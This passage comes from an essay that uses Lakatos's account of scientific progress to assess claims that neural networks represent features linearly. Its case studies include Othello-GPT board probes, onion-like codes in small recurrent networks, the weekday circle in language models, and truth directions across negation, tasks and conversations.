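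Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. A small non-linear probe got as few as 1.7% wrong. When the researchers changed the activations until this probe's output showed a different board, the model's moves changed to fit that board. Li and colleagues concluded that any internal representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form".

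The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suspected that the model used a simpler code. His *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. The model plays both sides, so the neuron was tracking whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than the disc's colour.

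This explains why the linear probes failed. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $s$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when $ms = 1$. Suppose a probe calculates $am + bs + c$ and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. The results for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), must both be positive, and they sum to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. The results for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also sum to $2c$, but neither can be positive, so $c$ cannot be positive. No such probe can satisfy both conditions, even if the activations encode $m$ and $s$ perfectly.

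The scores fit this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the other colours would get about 76% right. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, measured 75% at best for black and white:

| Probe | Accuracy at the first point measured | Best accuracy |
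|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The new description also made predictions that a non-linear code for colour did not. If the model represents "mine", a probe for black trained only on black's turns should work on white's turns once its answers are reversed. Nanda reports that it works reasonably well. Adding one fixed direction to the residual stream should also be enough to change an opponent's disc into the current player's. Nanda and colleagues tried this on 1,000 positions, at every layer. Judged against the edited board, the model's predicted moves contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The earlier method, which adjusted the activations repeatedly by gradient descent, left 0.12 errors.

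Some attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. These heads switched between odd and even moves every turn, whereas a head that followed black would not have switched.

This was progress in Lakatos's sense. Nanda based the idea on a few neurons, so the accuracy of the probes on all 64 squares counts as new by Zahar's standard. Nanda reports hearing second-hand that Chris Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing extra computation on a linear code. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected a truly non-linear code.

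The repair is risky, as Nanda and colleagues illustrate with gravity. Suppose a neuron holds the square of the distance between two bodies. This is a non-linear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. Any code is linear for some suitably redefined feature, so if features can be redefined freely, no result can refute the hypothesis that models code features linearly. "Mine" and "yours" were a good redefinition because they also predicted how to edit the model.

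The new description doesn't explain every result. From about the middle of the game, the model often has the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Editing the board still works in these positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer model also formed a linear board representation but didn't use it to choose moves.

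### A code made of sizes

The Othello result removed an apparent counterexample to the linear hypothesis, but an older kind of network, the recurrent network, provided a real one. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks to memorise and then repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. Such a network reads one symbol at a time and has to store the whole sequence in a single activation. Even the smallest network, with 48 numbers per activation, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

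The researchers first supposed that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. To test this, they searched for subspaces they could swap between two sequences to make the network repeat one sequence with some symbols from the other. They then tried the same for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both tests worked in large networks and failed in small ones.

While looking for another explanation, they noticed that the small networks let in less and less of each new symbol as the sequence went on. This suggested that a symbol's position might be stored as the size of its contribution. A two-symbol version shows how such a code works. Let *a* be (1, 0) and *b* be (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol by 1 and the second by 0.1:

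| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| *b b* | (0, 1.1) |
| *b a* | (0.1, 1) |
| *a b* | (1, 0.1) |
| *a a* | (1.1, 0) |

A cut at 0.5 on the first coordinate identifies the first symbol. But the second symbol alternates *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* down the table, so no single cut separates the two cases. All four activations lie on one straight line, so no other direction does better. The network can still read the code by identifying the largest component, subtracting it, and then reading what remains, which Csordás and colleagues compare to peeling an onion.

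Their new hypothesis predicted that one could replace a symbol by adding the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position. In the example, adding 0.1 × (1, −1) changes *a b* into *a a*. These are the shares of successful edits under each hypothesis:

| Numbers per activation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
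| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled symbol vectors | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The scaled edits work almost as well in the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces, so their success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence that the small networks use a different code also depends on the linear edits failing there. To check that their search for subspaces wasn't too weak for small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without feeding each output back in, and the same search succeeded. The peeling account also implies that a probe shouldn't be able to read the whole sequence at once, and both linear and ordinary non-linear probes failed to do so.

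This refutes the strong linear hypothesis for neural networks in general, and new predictions from the replacement hypothesis came true. It doesn't refute the strong hypothesis for large language models, because the researchers didn't test transformers and the code was the only one that worked in networks with 64 numbers or fewer. They suspect that language models might use similar codes, since these models also have to fit many features into a limited space. A counterexample from a few small networks also doesn't refute Smith's "vast majority" version.

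### The weekday circle

The counterexample from language models is the circle of weekdays. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. They then looked for groups that formed a feature of more than one dimension, without choosing weekdays in advance. A feature counted only if it was *irreducible*, meaning that no rotation splits it into simpler parts.

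The first kind of split divides a feature into statistically independent parts. If a model stored latitude and longitude in a plane, and the two were independent, we could describe them as two one-dimensional features. Four seasons at the corners of a square would also split this way. With a suitable rotation, the corners are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so knowing one coordinate doesn't help us predict the other. Seven equally common weekdays can't split this way. Independent coordinates would place them on a complete grid, which for seven points can only be a single line because seven is prime.

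In the second kind of split, the parts are never active together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues test for this by looking for a narrow band that contains as many of the points as possible. If a direction is active only for poodles, the points for all other breeds fall into one band at zero. But when the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, a narrow band contains at most two of them.

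Real activations don't meet either definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored each group on a scale instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, years and months ranked high, at 9th, 15th and 28th. But the researchers had already picked out these three by eye, and they couldn't interpret most of the other high-scoring groups.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle of weekdays to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8, although it has the circle too. The researchers fitted a plane in which the weekdays lie on a circle, moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place in that plane, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all questions. In early layers, this changed the answers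 almost as much as replacing the entire activation did.

The autoencoder's plane provided a stronger test, because the autoencoder had never seen the weekday questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, editing in this plane put the new answer's score ahead of the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the questions. The autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32 when used unchanged at layer 6, where the fitted plane had almost no effect. When the researchers moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

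These models read the starting day from a two-dimensional feature, but the interventions don't establish that the models add two days by rotating around the circle.

### What "linear" was supposed to mean

Olah responded to an early version of this work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah conceded that the definition Olah and colleagues had published in 2022 "conflates" two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considered the second claim the important one and proposed to keep the word "linear" for it. People sometimes summarise the response as saying that "linear" never meant one-dimensional, which leaves out the concession about the 2022 definition.

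Features behave linearly in this sense if the activation is the sum of the vectors of the features present, and a feature becomes more intense when its vector gets longer. A circle of weekdays can satisfy both conditions. Engels and colleagues agree, and explain in the published version that they call the circle non-linear only in the sense that it needs more than one dimension.

In *Proofs and Refutations*, which Olah recommends in the same note, Lakatos uses the term "monster-barring" for changing a definition to keep out a counterexample. Olah's change is more than monster-barring, because the new definition has consequences of its own. If longer vectors mean more intense features, the circle must be a slice through a cone, with every point on a ray from zero and the whole circle shrinking to zero as the feature fades.

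Engels and colleagues found that the weekday groups are best described as cones, with intensity as the radius. This is only weak evidence that the model's activations form cones, because the study looked at autoencoder reconstructions. These are sums of positive multiples of fixed directions, which easily form cones. A better test would measure the shape directly in activations from texts that mention a weekday with varying prominence.

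Anthropic's note also suggests how to tell a multidimensional feature from seven separate ones. If the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one continuous feature. In a similar test in the published paper by Engels and colleagues, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did at layer 30 of Mistral, and results for the other days were similar. But *Spokes, not a Ring* found gaps, so the evidence for a continuous circle is mixed.

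The weekday circle therefore refutes the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, if we count "day of the week" as one feature. The claim that features add and scale was only clarified, and the circle doesn't contradict it. The code in the small recurrent networks is evidence against this second claim. Its contributions still add up, but in the two-symbol example, multiplying the second symbol's contribution by ten turns it into a contribution for the first position instead of a more intense one for the second.

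### One direction for truth

Claims about how models represent truth have gone through more revisions than either of these. By 2023, several groups had trained probes to classify statements as true or false, but Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some probes failed on statements containing "not". Those probes had apparently learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

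Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to remove such ambiguities by using simple statements in fixed forms, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." They also used translations from Spanish, comparisons of numbers, and versions of the statements with "not", "and" or "or". To find where the model stores whether a statement is true, they took the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto. Some of the replacements that moved the model's output towards "true" were at the end of the sentence, so they studied the activations there.

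True and false statements separated clearly in PCA plots for the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly. But their plots didn't show a single direction for all datasets, and they wrote that the axes align "often, but not always". "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion model but in the same direction in the 70-billion model. In the smaller model, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction.

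Marks and Tegmark suggested that a second feature was interfering, such as how closely two words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". The probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text behaved similarly, with a correlation with truth of 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the single direction into a plane. A simplified version explains the earlier results. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the activation is $(\tau, k\tau p)$, where $k$ is the strength of the part that depends on negation. Ordinary statements then separate along $(1, k)$ and negated ones along $(1, -k)$, and the cosine between these directions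 is

$$\frac{1-k^2}{1+k^2}$$

The two directions are nearly opposite when $k$ is large, perpendicular when $k$ is 1, and nearly the same when $k$ is small, so a value of $k$ that falls from layer to layer would produce the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw. A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns the direction $(1, k)$. If $k = 2$, it gives a true negated statement, which lies at $(1, -2)$, a score of $1 - 4 = -3$ and classifies it as false. A probe trained on both kinds of statement learns the first coordinate, which works for both.

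The revision counts as progress, at least for simple factual statements, because it did more than save the hypothesis by explaining the old failures. It also implied that a similar plane should appear in other models, and Bürger and colleagues report one in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Researchers have similarly widened the claim about refusal from a single direction to several dimensions.

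### From statements to tasks

A probe that handles negation may still fail on a different kind of task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear probes trained on seven datasets to detect whether a model was producing correct information failed to transfer between tasks. The probes' directions for different tasks were largely perpendicular, and probes restricted to a few coordinates used almost entirely different coordinates for each task.

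The angles are weaker evidence than the failed transfer. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and noise can make even identical directions look unrelated. Suppose two tasks share a direction of length 1, but each estimate includes random noise of length 3. The cosine between the estimates is then only about 0.1. Splitting one task's data in half and comparing the directions from each half would show how much of the angle comes from noise.

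A single probe may work on every task even if a probe trained on one task fails on the others. Suppose a model stores truth for geography, arithmetic and medicine in three separate coordinates. For each statement, the coordinate for its subject is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the other two are 0. A probe trained on geography uses only the geography coordinate, so it fails on arithmetic. But the probe (1, 1, 1) adds the three coordinates and classifies statements in all three subjects correctly. One direction therefore separates true from false statements in all three subjects, although the model has no shared representation of truth.

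The choice of layer can also make a shared direction hard to find. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks, so a comparison at one layer could miss a direction that two tasks share at another layer. The directions also varied with task difficulty, and instructing the model to judge correctness changed how well the probes generalised. Anyone claiming that a truth direction is universal therefore has to specify which instructions and tasks the claim covers.

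*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile these results by proposing that general and specific truth directions coexist. On its own, this proposal would only explain away failed predictions, because no result could count against it. A probe that transfers would be said to have found a general direction, and one that fails to transfer would be said to have found a specific one.

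The paper also reports that a version of cosine similarity that accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others predicted how well a probe would transfer, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. The same relationship held in simulations, so it may largely be a fact about linear probes rather than about truth. Researchers can still use it to estimate from the geometry whether a probe will work in a new domain.

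The interventions fit the three-subject example, since directions specific to one domain steered the model better than general ones did. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that a general probe may be a combination of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output. This explanation came after the result, but researchers could test it by removing the specific directions from the general one and checking whether the remainder still affects the output.

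### Truth during a conversation

Even within one task, a direction can give a different reading later in the same conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked directions for factuality and ethics through conversations. The model could represent information as factual at the start and as non-factual later, or the reverse. These reversals were generally consistent across many layers. The representation of generic information unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same.

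That last result is an important control, because generic facts should also have become unreadable if the direction had stopped working. It seems more likely that the direction still separates two kinds of statement, but the model has moved some statements from one side to the other. The direction may represent something like "true according to this conversation" rather than a fixed belief about the world.

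*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason for a model to learn this. It describes a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Telling them apart therefore helped the model predict what came next, and a linear separation between them emerged during training. On this account, a model benefits from distinguishing kinds of text, so a change of context might well change whether it classes a statement as true.

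This revision is ad hoc unless it predicts something new. One prediction is that the readings will return to their original side if the user ends a role-play and asks for plain facts, even though the earlier conversation is still in the model's input. If they stayed reversed, that would be evidence against the idea that the direction follows the current context. Until someone settles this, a company that monitors a model for falsehoods shouldn't assume that a probe validated on single statements will still work at the end of a long conversation.

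The table applies Lakatos's rule to each revision:

| Original claim | Failed prediction | Revision | New prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Othello model represents the board linearly | Linear probes can read black and white | The directions are for "mine" and "yours" | Adding a fixed direction changes which moves the model considers legal | Progress |
| All features in neural networks are directions | Small recurrent networks have a subspace for each position | These networks store position as size | Edits scaled for the position work, and all-at-once probes fail | Strong form refuted; the revision is progress, but only for small recurrent networks |
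| Every feature is one-dimensional | The weekday feature splits into one-dimensional parts | Features can have several dimensions but must add and scale | Circles are slices through cones | One-dimensional claim refuted; "linear" clarified, with weak support for the new prediction |
| One direction separates true from false statements | Probes trained on ordinary statements work on negated ones | Truth occupies a plane | Other models have a similar plane | Progress for simple statements |
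| Truth directions are the same for all tasks | Probes transfer between tasks | General and specific directions exist side by side | Geometric similarity predicts transfer | Useful prediction, but the general idea could absorb almost any result |
| A truth direction reads a stable belief | Statements stay on the same side during a conversation | The direction follows what is true in the current context | Readings return when a role-play ends | Open |
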